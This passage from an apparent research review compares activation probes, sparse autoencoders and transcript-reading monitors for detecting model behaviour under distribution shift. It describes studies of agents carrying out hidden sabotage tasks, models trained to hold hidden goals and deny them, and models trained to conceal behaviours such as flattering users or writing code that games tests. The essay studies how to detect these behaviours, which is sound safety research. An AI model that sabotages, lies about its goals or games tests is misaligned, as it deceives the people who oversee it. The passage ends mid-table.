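This is evidence that descriptions of activations can improve predictions under shift, at least on one model with one training set. But Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that they did not check the role of the chosen directions by removing them while the model ran.

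### Probes against monitors that see only text

The tests so far mostly compared ways of reading activations. Comparing a probe with a monitor that reads only a transcript tests whether activations provide information that the text does not. They can, because a network computes its activations from its whole input using its weights, whereas the monitor may see only part of that input and does not have the weights.

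Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, tested this on a larger scale than earlier studies. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of them containing a statement that the context shows to be false, and trained four types of probe on them. These ranged from averages of linear probes at several layers to a small transformer that reads activations across many layers and tokens. The main test used agents that worked on tasks with software tools. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to carry out a hidden task that the user had not requested. After each action, the researchers appended a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

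The text monitors were language models that read the transcript and rated how suspicious each action was. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of environments and 0.980 in another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best text monitors. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. When each was set to flag 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than the main text monitor did. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can hide a large difference at the one that matters in practice.

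Three features of the design probably affected these margins. The probes had a large labelled training set, while the text monitors worked from instructions. The monitors did not see the agent's system prompt or reasoning, whereas the system prompt normally influences the activations that the probes read. The companies that serve several leading models blocked many of the monitoring requests, so those models' low scores are a poor measure of how well they could have done.

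Another test removed the clues from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues used two models, trained to have different hidden goals and deny them. Both models denied having one of those goals, which was a lie for one model and true for the other. A text monitor has to give identical transcripts the same score, so its AUROC on such pairs would be 0.5. The probe's was 0.995. It could separate the models because their training had changed their weights, and therefore their activations, in different ways.

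But text monitors are only one kind of black-box predictor. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "No" and "Yes". Across eight models with hidden goals, this method, which uses only inputs and outputs, had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their most flexible probe. For this task, activations were far more informative than a transcript but no more informative than the model's output probabilities after a suitable question. On the sabotage tests, the best probes did better than this method.

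EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had less success with probes in a lie-detection contest in July 2026. Its best text-only method used a small language model to check the facts in each reply and reached an AUROC of 0.926. Adding information from the suspect model raised this to 0.945. Most of that information was again the probability the model gave to "yes" or "no" when asked about its own honesty. The contest classed these probabilities as internal information, although they are outputs. The combined method used a linear probe only when the transcript included tool use and contained no claims to check.

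EleutherAI restricted the probe in this way because its probes were unreliable outside their training data. When the group later tested five of them on a broader collection of datasets, each probe reliably gave honest replies higher deception scores than lies on at least one dataset. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that performance kept improving as they increased their training data from about 3,000 examples to 153,000. The breadth of the training data may explain much of the difference between the two teams' results, though they also used different probes and follow-up questions.

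A text monitor can sometimes do well even when the reply it judges contains no information. EleutherAI selected 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and gave all of them the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Three language models judging whether each reply was a lie had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.76. Checking whether one of the judges could answer the question gave about 0.82. Language models learn from similar texts, so whether one can answer a question is a clue to whether another can. As in the experiment with the two sizes of Gemma 2, this makes it possible to predict accurately without explaining the model being tested.

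### Searching for hidden behaviours

Using a classifier requires knowing which property to look for, and an auditor of a new model often doesn't know. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An automated investigator, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to each model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. The investigator audited every model 16 times with each tool, for 896 audits per tool.

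| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many simulated user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
| Many replies with the opening words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Conversation with activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to activations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group of models. Tools that used internal information helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing it. On those models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training.

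A tool can have a low success rate even when it provides useful information. On models that wrote code to pass specific tests instead of solving the problem, the sparse autoencoder revealed latents related to competitive programming, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In another case, latents about regulation helped the investigator find a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, while conversation alone succeeded in 1 of 16. Two of the text-based tools succeeded in 15 of 16.

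These results are useful for choosing auditing tools, but they measure the tool and the investigator together. They also depend on how the models acquired their behaviour. The most successful tool, which prompts the model to continue a piece of text, worked especially well on models trained on documents, with success rates above 80%.

### What each test varies

The table sets out the target of each test and the information available to the competitors.

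| Test | What is predicted | What the competitors see | Does any use a causal account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Facts about a text or its subject | Raw activations, or latents computed from them | No; some latents have verbal descriptions |
| Smith and colleagues | Whether a request has harmful intent | Raw activations, latents, or the autoencoder's reconstruction | No; some latents have verbal descriptions |
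| Tillman and Mossing | Content of a text; whether the model's own answer is correct | Raw activations, latents, or the model's "Yes" and "No" probabilities | No |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Content of a text; whether a model will answer correctly | Latents, raw activations, or word frequencies | No |
| Heindrich and colleagues | Whether a question is answerable | Raw activations or latents | No |
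| Natarajan and colleagues | Whether the model's response is deceptive | Raw activations, with different training instructions | No |
| Yoo and Skapars | Whether the model's response is deceptive | All directions in the activations, or a selection of them | No; descriptions guide the selection |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Whether the model's action is sabotage or its statement is false | Activations, transcripts, or output probabilities | No |
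| EleutherAI | Whether the model's reply is a lie | Transcripts, with or without output probabilities and a probe | No |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Which hidden behaviour a model has | Conversation, alone or with one extra tool | No; steering changes activations, but only to elicit evidence |

When a dense probe beats a sparse autoencoder probe, the result shows only that one way of reading activations worked better than another. Both probes use the model's internals, and neither includes a causal account of how the model works. Comparisons between probes and text monitors do vary access to the internals, but the probes in them include no causal account either. Huang and colleagues came closer to testing such an account by building predictors from variables they had located through interventions.

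Several of these tests also score predictors on facts about the input, whereas an explanation of how a model produces its behaviour should predict what the model does. Suppose a researcher knew exactly how Gemma decides whether to refuse a request. If a disguised harmful request got past that process, the researcher would correctly predict that Gemma would comply. But on the test Smith and colleagues used, a predictor that treated this request as harmless would be scored as wrong, because the label records the user's intent.

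## What a negative probing result implies

A predictor can lose such a benchmark even when it describes the model correctly, because the labels may not record what the model does. The step from "the sparse autoencoder probe lost" to "mechanistic understanding does not help under distribution shift" therefore needs more than the scores. It needs at least four further assumptions:

1. The autoencoder's latents match the concepts that the network itself uses.
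2. The labelled property is a simple function of a few of those concepts.
3. Limiting a probe to a few latents steers it towards the true signal and away from spurious correlations.
4. The finished probe expresses a mechanism.

If all four assumptions are true and mechanistic understanding helps under shift, the sparse probe should win. When it loses, we cannot tell from the score alone whether understanding failed to help or one of the assumptions was false.

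### Whether autoencoders find the network's concepts

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers test autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them. They trained four autoencoder designs, setting the number of latents and the number active at once to the true values. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction closely matched it.

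| Design | Features recovered when all are equally common | Features recovered when some are much rarer than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |

Real models resemble the right-hand column more closely. In that column, all four autoencoder designs captured about 71% of the variance in the activations, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The features they recovered were mainly the most common ones. This could matter a great deal under distribution shift, because the feature that identifies an unfamiliar jailbreak may be rare in ordinary text. It would also fit Smith and colleagues' finding that training a probe on an autoencoder's reconstruction lowered accuracy only slightly on familiar data but much more on shifted data.

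The artificial features in this experiment occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) used 16,384 features, some of which tended to occur together and many of which formed hierarchies, as "golden retriever" falls under "dog". It scored each latent as a detector of its best-matching feature, using F1, which is high only if a detector finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. The best autoencoder design averaged about 0.88, while linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974. Each label was a single feature and the data did not shift, so neither a complicated concept nor a failure to extrapolate can explain the gap. The gap may arise partly because an autoencoder with fewer latents than there are features tends to blend several features into one latent.

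Korznikov and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on real activations with versions in which they fixed some parts at or near random values. On Gemma 2 2B, the best single latent for a concept classified it with an average accuracy of 0.72 in a trained autoencoder and 0.69 in one with random decoder directions. Verbal descriptions of the latents were also nearly as accurate for the randomised versions as for the trained ones.

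These results do not show that training achieves nothing. A sparse probe reads the encoder's output, and the encoder could still learn in two of the three randomised versions. When the encoder's directions were random, accuracy fell to 0.64 (chance is 0.50). Trained autoencoders did significantly better at sparse probing in 21 of 30 comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

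For most current designs, the assumption that latents match the underlying concepts fails on artificial data, and nobody has established it for real models. A mismatch would be enough to explain why sparse probes lose.

### Whether the labelled property is simple

Smith and colleagues guessed that several of the possible faults they listed had contributed to the result. Better training might fix missing or poorly represented concepts. They thought the problem would be more basic if "harmful intent" were not a simple function of the model's concepts, because people want to detect things like harmful intent. But they were puzzled that a linear probe had generalised so well if the concept was that fuzzy.

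A property can be easy for a dense probe and hard for a sparse one, even with a perfect autoencoder. Suppose a request counts as harmful when the sum of 100 independent cues, all equally important, is above its median. A dense probe can add up all 100 cues and classify every request correctly. A sparse probe on 16 of them has a correlation of √(16/100) = 0.4 with the full sum. If the sums are roughly normally distributed, its accuracy is

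1/2 + arcsin(0.4)/π ≈ 0.63

Every latent in this example represents a real concept and has a correct description. The sparse probe fails only because it cannot use enough latents.

The model may also have a slightly different concept from the people who wrote the labels. In a discussion of the DeepMind results, one commenter imagined that the autoencoder had found "schmarmful intent", a concept that has a 0.98 correlation with the benchmark's definition of harmful intent. The commenter compared this to a general whose foreign recruits have their own idea of honour. Understanding their idea would help the general predict their behaviour, even if it is a poor guide to whether they are meeting the general's own standard of honour.

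For example, suppose a model refuses exactly the requests it represents as schmarmful, and that this concept matches the benchmark's human labels on 98% of ordinary requests but only 80% of disguised ones. A latent that captures the concept perfectly would score 80% on the disguised requests but predict refusals with 100% accuracy. A dense probe trained on the labels might score higher on the benchmark but predict refusals less accurately. The commenter suggested that failing to predict the model's future behaviour, such as whether it would refuse, would be stronger evidence against autoencoders than a low benchmark score.

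### Whether sparsity favours the true signal

Sparsity alone does not favour latents that generalise to new data. If researchers select latents by comparing their average activation on positive and negative examples, a latent that tracks a spurious feature can easily rank highest.

The question marks that Smith and colleagues found in their early data illustrate this. Suppose a question-mark latent is active on 60% of the harmless requests and none of the harmful ones, while a violence latent is active on 50% of the harmful requests and 5% of the harmless ones. The difference is 60 percentage points for question marks and 45 for violence, so a probe limited to one latent will use question marks and fail on harmful requests phrased as questions. The autoencoder has represented both features cleanly, and a person inspecting the latents can immediately see which one to distrust, but the automatic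 selection rule doesn't use that information.

Smith and colleagues suggested that removing suspicious latents might make sparse probes more promising, but they had already applied the same judgement when they cleaned the data, so both kinds of probe had benefited from it.

### Whether the probe expresses a mechanism

This assumption fails no matter how good the autoencoder is. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), one of the two main challenges of probing is that probes detect correlations in activations, not causal variables. Even if every latent in a sparse probe were a concept the network uses, the probe's weights would be fitted to the labels, not to what later layers do with those latents.

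Losing a probing benchmark is still some evidence against a set of latents, because latents that produce better explanations might also produce better probes. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely probe performance correlates with the quality of the explanations.

### Marks and Nanda on what the tests show

Soon after Smith and colleagues published their results in 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, discussed them on X with Sam Marks of Anthropic. Nanda said early hopes for sparse autoencoders had included a complete decomposition of activations into crisp concepts, and that such a decomposition should have done better in the tests.

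Marks disagreed, arguing that even if an autoencoder decomposed activations perfectly into understandable latents, sparse probes on those latents might not generalise much better than dense probes. On this view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. Marks thought this might have been true, but found the arguments for it rather weak and did not think it was really a claim about autoencoders or even neural networks.

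The example with 100 cues supports Marks, but in other cases a perfect decomposition helps a great deal. Suppose a network stores three concepts in two dimensions, with the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−1, −1), and adds up the directions of the concepts present. The training inputs contain B alone, A with B, or B with C, so their activations are (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). The linear probe for A with the widest margin tests whether the first component is above 0.5, which classifies all three correctly. A new input with A and C has the activation (0, −1), so the probe misses A. Someone who knows the three directions can work out that A plus C is the simplest combination that gives (0, −1), if concepts cannot have negative strengths.

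Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, ran a larger version of this test. They withheld certain combinations of concepts from the training data and tested predictions of whether one concept was present above a given strength. With the true directions, an algorithm that inferred the concepts separately for each activation led to about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, with 50 to 10,000 concepts. With up to 500 concepts, directions learned by an older method also gave higher accuracy than a linear probe (92% versus 83%). Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over linear probes at any size. Many of the directions they learned were badly wrong, and using the better algorithm with those directions did not solve the problem.

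These results qualify Marks's claim without refuting it. The label depended on only one concept, and the shift consisted entirely of new combinations of old concepts, so the test suited a perfect decomposition. The final classifier could also use every concept the algorithm recovered, so its success did not come from being limited to a few. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, without any shift, the older method averaged 95.8% across eight tasks, against 95.6% for a linear probe and 94.6% for a sparse autoencoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that holds out combinations of concepts in natural language.

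Nanda defended the tests by arguing that if the case for sparse autoencoders is that they are useful, they should help with tasks that matter, such as detecting harmful intent. Nanda would have been content with a result slightly below the linear probe's, but took the large gap to mean that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts, either because harmful intent was not a true concept in the model or because the autoencoders were poor. Nanda also said that the team disagreed about how much weight to give this experiment. It was only part of a wider case against the autoencoders, which included failures on other tasks, known defects in the latents, and a shortage of convincing successes.

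The argument about usefulness is sound. A gap between a sparse probe and a dense one is weaker evidence that the latents are wrong, because the 100 cues produce a large gap even with perfect latents. The stronger evidence for Nanda's reading is that the probe on the whole reconstruction also did worse on shifted data. That result counts against the autoencoder, whether or not anyone can build a good explanation from better parts.

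Despite raising the objection, Marks thinks that when an obvious baseline from outside interpretability beats an autoencoder, people should almost always conclude that interpretability as a whole is less necessary than they had thought. A linear probe counts as such a baseline if researchers use the direction it finds only for classification. So when linear probes win, Marks would have many readers draw a broader conclusion than Nanda did. But this conclusion is about whether a task requires understanding, and it leaves open whether a correct explanation of the model would still predict its behaviour after a shift.

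### Letting people use what they understand

Marks proposed that a fair test of interpretability would instead have researchers read the descriptions of the latents and use their own judgement to decide which to keep.

SHIFT, an earlier method that Marks helped develop, works this way. In one test, a classifier had to identify people's professions from short biographies after training on data in which gender was a misleading clue. Researchers found latents related to gender and removed their influence on the classifier. Marks thinks the impressive part is that they needed no labelled data that separated gender from profession. Once they knew about the spurious correlation, they could remove it by understanding the latents.

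Later work found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than it seemed and became less confident that SHIFT would succeed on harder ones. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would often arise in practice, since a team willing to put significant effort into interpretability could put the same effort into collecting better data. Marks would reply that some distinctions are hard to isolate with data. For instance, it may be hard to find examples that separate a model that reports what it thinks is correct from one that reports what its user thinks is correct.

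Kantamneni et al. and Yoo & Skapars came fairly close to the proposal by using verbal descriptions to choose latents or directions, although language models did the judging. Neither team tested an account of how the model produces its behaviour, but both used more understanding than is needed to pick latents by their average strength.

### How far one result should move a belief

Bayes' rule makes the disagreement about the strength of the evidence more precise. Let H be the claim that mechanistic understanding helps to predict models under shift. After a loss, its probability is

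P(H | loss) = P(H)·P(loss | H) / [P(H)·P(loss | H) + P(not H)·P(loss | not H)]

Suppose we start by giving H a probability of 0.5, and we think a sparse probe would lose with probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.7 if it is false. After a loss, the probability of H is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.35), or about 0.46. Now suppose the predictor embodies a correct mechanism, so that it would lose with probability only 0.2 if H is true. The same loss would then lower the probability of H to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.35), or about 0.22.

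These numbers are invented, but the 0.6 can be interpreted as follows. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a sparse probe is a good stand-in for a mechanistic predictor. If it is, it loses with probability 0.2 when H is true; otherwise, it loses with probability 0.7 whether or not H is true. The overall probability of a loss when H is true is then 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.6. One in five is about the chance that four independent assumptions are all true if each has a two-thirds chance of being true.

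| Chance that the sparse probe is a good stand-in | Probability of H after one loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.22 |

A reader who is confident that a sparse probe expresses no mechanism, and that its success would not correlate with the success of a good explanation, should make only a small update from a negative result, near the top of the table. A reader who expects the two to correlate can reasonably make a larger update.

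Nanda's wider case raises the question of how several losses add up. If ten losses were independent, each with a probability of 0.6 if H is true and 0.7 if it is false, the probability of H would fall from 0.5 to about 0.18. But published tests often share a weakness. Both Smith and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues, for example, tested JumpReLU autoencoders from a public collection called Gemma Scope. If each sparse probe still has a one in five chance of being a good stand-in, but the ten are either all good or all bad, ten losses lower the probability of H only to about 0.44. Further losses would barely change that probability and would mostly add to the evidence that sparse probes lose.

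### What the losses do support

Together with the experiments on artificial features, the negative results make it unlikely that current sparse autoencoders reliably recover a model's concepts. They also show that these autoencoders can lose useful information when it is most needed, and that a simple baseline can be strong. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes" because they are simple and boring but work.

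Sparse autoencoders are now less needed in practice for detecting a known property when labelled data is available. Barez and colleagues report that supervised methods often do better at both detecting concepts and steering models towards them, and recommend sparse autoencoders mainly for exploration. Developers seem to be making a similar choice, as *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes the growing use of activation probes to monitor deployed models.

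Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that the conflicting results can be reconciled, because sparse autoencoders may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but powerful tools for discovering unknown ones. This distinction fits the probing benchmarks well, because their labels specify the concept in advance. It fits less well with later work by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoders gave an investigator little help in discovering hidden behaviours. Sparse autoencoders may be better at discovery than at classification and still be worse at discovery than talking to the model.

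The losses do not show that explanations fail under distribution shift. Nor do they show that the activations lack information about the concept, since the dense probe could detect it. They are evidence for black-box methods only where a black-box method was one of the competitors.

### The same standard for positive results

If a loss by a sparse probe is weak evidence against mechanistic understanding, a win must be weak evidence for it. With the probabilities used above, a win by the sparse probe would raise the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.15), or about 0.57, while a win by a predictor that embodies a mechanism would raise it to about 0.73.

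*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), for example, reports that sparse autoencoders can detect small shifts in prompts that lower a language model's performance, and that the resulting measures can help choose examples for further training. This is useful for studying distribution shift, but it shows only that the latents carry a signal about unfamiliar inputs. Explaining why the model fails on those inputs would require identifying which parts of it stop working and predicting the mistakes that follow.

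Some benchmarks on which autoencoders do well are also unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited several standard measures on artificial data with known features. One of them, spurious correlation removal, is similar to Marks's fair test but automated. It trains a classifier on data with a misleading clue, removes the latents most closely associated with the clue, and measures how much of the bias disappears. A perfect set of latents, built from the true features, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. When the benchmark removed 50 latents or more, better autoencoders tended to get worse scores. A human might choose the latents better than the automatic rule does, but a good score on this benchmark is little evidence that anyone has understood a model.

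Sparse probing did much better in the audit, and its scores generally rose with how well an autoencoder had recovered the true features. For single features, however, almost every trained autoencoder scored above 0.99 when the probe could use 16 latents, although their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An autoencoder could therefore score almost perfectly with a mediocre dictionary. Chanin also found that, on a common version of the test with five datasets and one latent, two single runs have to differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. Korznikov and colleagues reported a smaller gap, 0.03, between trained and randomised autoencoders. They averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but a measure this coarse is poorly suited to showing whether training matters.

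### Whether the claim can still fail

A sceptic may reply that this defence makes the claim untestable. Whenever a predictor built with interpretability tools loses, its defenders can say that it did not contain a real mechanism, and if they always do so, "real" will come to mean "successful".

This charge has some force because Marks, like Smith and colleagues, raised these doubts only after the results were known. A reason to discount a test is more convincing when someone gives it in advance, because nobody knows yet which side it will help.

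Anyone can check whether a predictor contains a mechanism without knowing its benchmark score. A predictor passes if it includes a description of the parts that produce the behaviour and how they are connected, and if its predictions follow from that description. Sparse probes would fail this check even if they had won every benchmark. The defence that probe benchmarks do not test mechanistic understanding becomes evasive only if its supporters apply the check when sparse probes lose and ignore it when the probes win, or if they refuse to name any predictor that would pass.

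The defender also has to accept that setting aside the probing benchmarks does not establish the claim. If a predictor that passes the check does worse than a good black-box method, the defender has to count that as a loss.

In the discussion of the DeepMind results, Marks argued that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should already be useful. This view exposes interpretability to failure sooner, because those who hold it cannot blame every disappointment on the lack of a complete explanation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly measures progress through feedback on practical stand-in tasks, though success on such a task is evidence of understanding only if the task requires understanding.

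Nanda's complaint that good uses for sparse autoencoders should not be so hard to find also applies to explanations. Researchers have spent years looking inside language models, so if explanations that predict behaviour under shift were easy to obtain, we would expect to see many of them by now. Their scarcity is evidence against the claim that researchers can obtain them with current tools. This evidence is weaker because most of the teams in these comparisons were trying to build a classifier rather than write an explanation.

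## Predictors built on causally located features

Few explanations predict behaviour under shift, but two studies have tested predictors that start from an explanation. In both, researchers took a small causal model of how a language model does a task and used interchange interventions to find where the network stores the causal model's variables. They then used that part of the activations to predict the network's behaviour on shifted data. Huang and colleagues did this in 2025 for ordinary-language questions, and a second team tried the same methods on computer code in November 2026.

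### Five tasks and ten shifts

Huang and colleagues predicted whether Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer a prompt correctly, so the label describes the model's own behaviour. They chose five tasks for which earlier research had proposed at least a partial causal model.

| Task | What the model has to do | Variable in the causal model | Where the network stores it |
|---|---|---|---|
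| Indirect object | Give the name that a sentence does not repeat | Whether the answer is the first or second name | Second mention of the repeated name |
| Price | Say whether a price lies between two bounds | Two comparisons, one with each bound | The whole-number part of the price |
| City | Give the country a city is in | The country | Last token of the city's name |
| Multiple choice | Answer exam questions from many subjects | The position of the answer | Last token of the prompt |
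| Harry Potter | Obey an instruction not to reveal knowledge of the books | Whether to refuse | Last token of the prompt |

For each task they changed the prompts in two ways. For example, they wrote the names in the indirect-object sentences in Chinese, replaced the dollar sign in the price task with another currency's, and added a fifth option, "The correct answer is A", to exam questions whose answer was not A. They looked for changes that lowered the model's accuracy without changing the rule for the right answer. Accuracy fell by between 1 and 27 percentage points. Every test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

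The two main alternatives to the causal methods were output confidence and an ordinary linear probe. Output confidence is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the first few tokens of its answer, or to the tokens that state the answer. The probe is trained on the activation at the last token of the prompt, using examples of right and wrong answers.

### Counterfactual simulation

Counterfactual simulation checks whether the located variable would produce the model's answer in other, familiar prompts. It has four steps.

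1. Collect familiar prompts that the model answers correctly, and use distributed alignment search to find the subspace that stores the variable.
2. Run the model on the new prompt, and record its answer and the part of its activation in that subspace.
3. Copy that part into each of k familiar prompts and let the model finish.
4. Count how often the result is what the causal model predicts.

The score is

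(1/k) Σᵢ 1[answer to familiar prompt i after the swap = answer the causal model predicts]

This is interchange intervention accuracy for a single source input. Suppose a new sentence mentions Li Bai and then Du Fu, repeats Du Fu, and the model answers "Li Bai", the name mentioned first. If the position variable produced that answer, copying the variable's value into a sentence about Anna and Tom should make the model answer "Anna", whatever it answered before. If copying has this effect in nine of ten familiar sentences, the score is 0.9.

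Using many familiar prompts averages out everything in the activation that lies outside the subspace. Huang and colleagues call these other contents the background B and write the quantity they want as

P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)]

where V is the variable and Y is the answer. A second version of the score uses the probabilities of the first few answer tokens, for tasks where it is hard to extract a definite answer from the text.

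### Value probing

Value probing uses the same subspace but makes no swaps when it scores a new prompt. Researchers train a linear classifier on correctly answered familiar prompts to read the variable's value, such as "first" or "second". On a new prompt, the score is the probability of the most likely value:

score = maxᵢ p(V = vᵢ)

The score is the larger of the classifier's two probabilities, whichever value it belongs to. If the classifier gives "first" a probability of 0.97, the score is 0.97. If it gives the two values 0.55 and 0.45, the score is 0.55, and the method treats the model's answer as less trustworthy.

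This takes only one run of the model, while counterfactual simulation takes k additional runs. Unlike an ordinary probe, neither method needs examples of wrong answers, which can be rare and hard to collect.

The two methods detect different errors. The earlier network outputs sign(a + 2cb), where c is a gate that is closed on familiar inputs. If the right answer is always the sign of a, the network wrongly outputs −1 on a new input with a = +1, b = −1 and the gate open. When we copy a from this input into familiar inputs, the network outputs +1 on all of them. This differs from its output of −1 on the new input, so counterfactual simulation gives a score of 0. Value probing reads a = +1 with complete confidence and misses the error.

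| What goes wrong on the new input | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|
| The variable's value is unclear | Low score | Low score |
| The value is right, but another part overrides it | Low score | High score, misses the error |
| The value is clear but wrong, and the answer follows it | High score, misses the error | High score, misses the error |

The table assumes that counterfactual simulation takes the expected value of the variable from the model's own answer. Huang and colleagues write that it can also come from the prompt in the indirect-object task. If it does, the method also catches the third kind of error, but whoever applies it has already worked out the right answer and could compare it with the model's directly. A few lines of code could do that for the indirect-object and price tasks, so these two tasks are useful for testing whether errors can be traced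 to a known variable. The city task is closer to practical use because the method needs only the model's own answer.

### Results on shifted prompts

Counterfactual simulation was the best predictor on eight of the ten shifts and raised average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. The clearest case is the indirect-object task with Chinese names, where the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%.

| Predictor | AUROC, familiar prompts | AUROC, Chinese names |
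|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Output confidence | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.822 | 0.607 |

On familiar prompts, the causal methods had no general advantage. The ordinary probe beat counterfactual simulation on the price task (0.955 against 0.907) and the Harry Potter task (0.940 against 0.919), and output confidence was slightly better on the exam questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the exam questions share little except their multiple-choice format, so the causal model covers only a small part of what the network does to answer them.

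A follow-up on the city task varied the strength of the shift. Each version of the prompt included two example cities from the same country, each labeled with that country. With cities in Vietnam, the model's accuracy barely fell, and the best of four measures of output confidence did as well as counterfactual simulation (0.933 against 0.932). With cities in Suriname, accuracy fell by 18 points, and the score for output confidence dropped to 0.739 while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931. The argument from causal invariance leads us to expect this pattern.

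Value probing was much less successful. It averaged 0.745 over the ten shifts, compared with 0.714 for the ordinary probe and 0.723 for a standard measure of output confidence. It scored only 0.611 with Chinese names. It did much worse than the ordinary probe on both shifts of the city task, perhaps because it had to separate the names of 158 countries, while most other variables have only a few values. Knowing where the network stores a variable is therefore not enough to make a good predictor.

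### The same probe in two places

Counterfactual simulation differs from an ordinary probe in several ways, so its success doesn't show how much the location contributed. In a more controlled comparison, Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe, with the same labels for right and wrong answers, at the location of the causal variable.

| Shift | Probe at last token of prompt | Probe at causal variable | Difference |
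|---|---|---|---|
| Price: new currency | 0.627 | 0.693 | +0.066 |
| Price: typos | 0.840 | 0.862 | +0.022 |
| Indirect object: Chinese names | 0.607 | 0.806 | +0.199 |
| Indirect object: rephrased | 0.444 | 0.665 | +0.221 |
| City: new language | 0.808 | 0.910 | +0.102 |
| City: new examples | 0.858 | 0.917 | +0.059 |
| Multiple choice: new option labels | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.000 |
| Multiple choice: misleading option | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.000 |
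| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.830 | 0.828 | −0.002 |
| Harry Potter: rephrased | 0.648 | 0.650 | +0.002 |

On the first six shifts, where the two locations differ, moving the probe raised AUROC every time, by 0.11 on average. On the last four, the network stores the variable at the last token of the prompt, so both columns describe practically the same probe. Their agreement is therefore not separate evidence for the causal account, but the variable's location explains why the common practice of reading the last token sometimes works well.

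This is the best evidence so far that causal location helps a predictor extrapolate. A wider search by Huang and colleagues also supports this. They found many locations across the network that predicted correctness on familiar prompts but very few that still did so after a shift, and those few were the ones with causal effects on the answer.

On the rephrased indirect-object sentences, however, a probe on background features scored 0.749, better than the probe at the causal variable. A token's position in the prompt may also matter for reasons unrelated to its causal role. Llama computes the activation at a token only from that token and earlier ones, so a change near the end of a prompt can't affect the activation at a name in the middle. The prompts in the paper's appendix suggest that switching to Chinese names also changed the words that begin the model's reply, which may have put a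 probe near the end at a disadvantage. Testing probes at several other tokens in the middle of the prompt would help separate the effect of position from that of causal role.

### Judging code in a new programming language

In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) tested both methods on two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote up to ten programs per problem, then judged each of its own programs with a single-token "Yes" or "No". A verdict was correct if the model accepted a program that passed the tests or rejected one that failed. Both models were mediocre judges, with a balanced accuracy between 57% and 74%, so a way to tell which verdicts to trust would be useful.

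The causal model had one variable, the verdict. Distributed alignment search looked for a six-dimensional subspace at the last token of the prompt that would transfer the verdict when copied from one program's run into another's. Counterfactual simulation copied this subspace into 16 fixed examples and measured how consistently the verdict transferred. The value probe read "Yes" or "No" from the six coordinates, and its confidence was |p(Yes) − ½|. An ordinary probe read the whole activation at the same token and was trained directly on labels of correct and incorrect verdicts.

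For the main test, Campos and colleagues trained each predictor on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on the other two, using problems it had not seen. These are the average AUROCs.

| Predictor of verdict correctness | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
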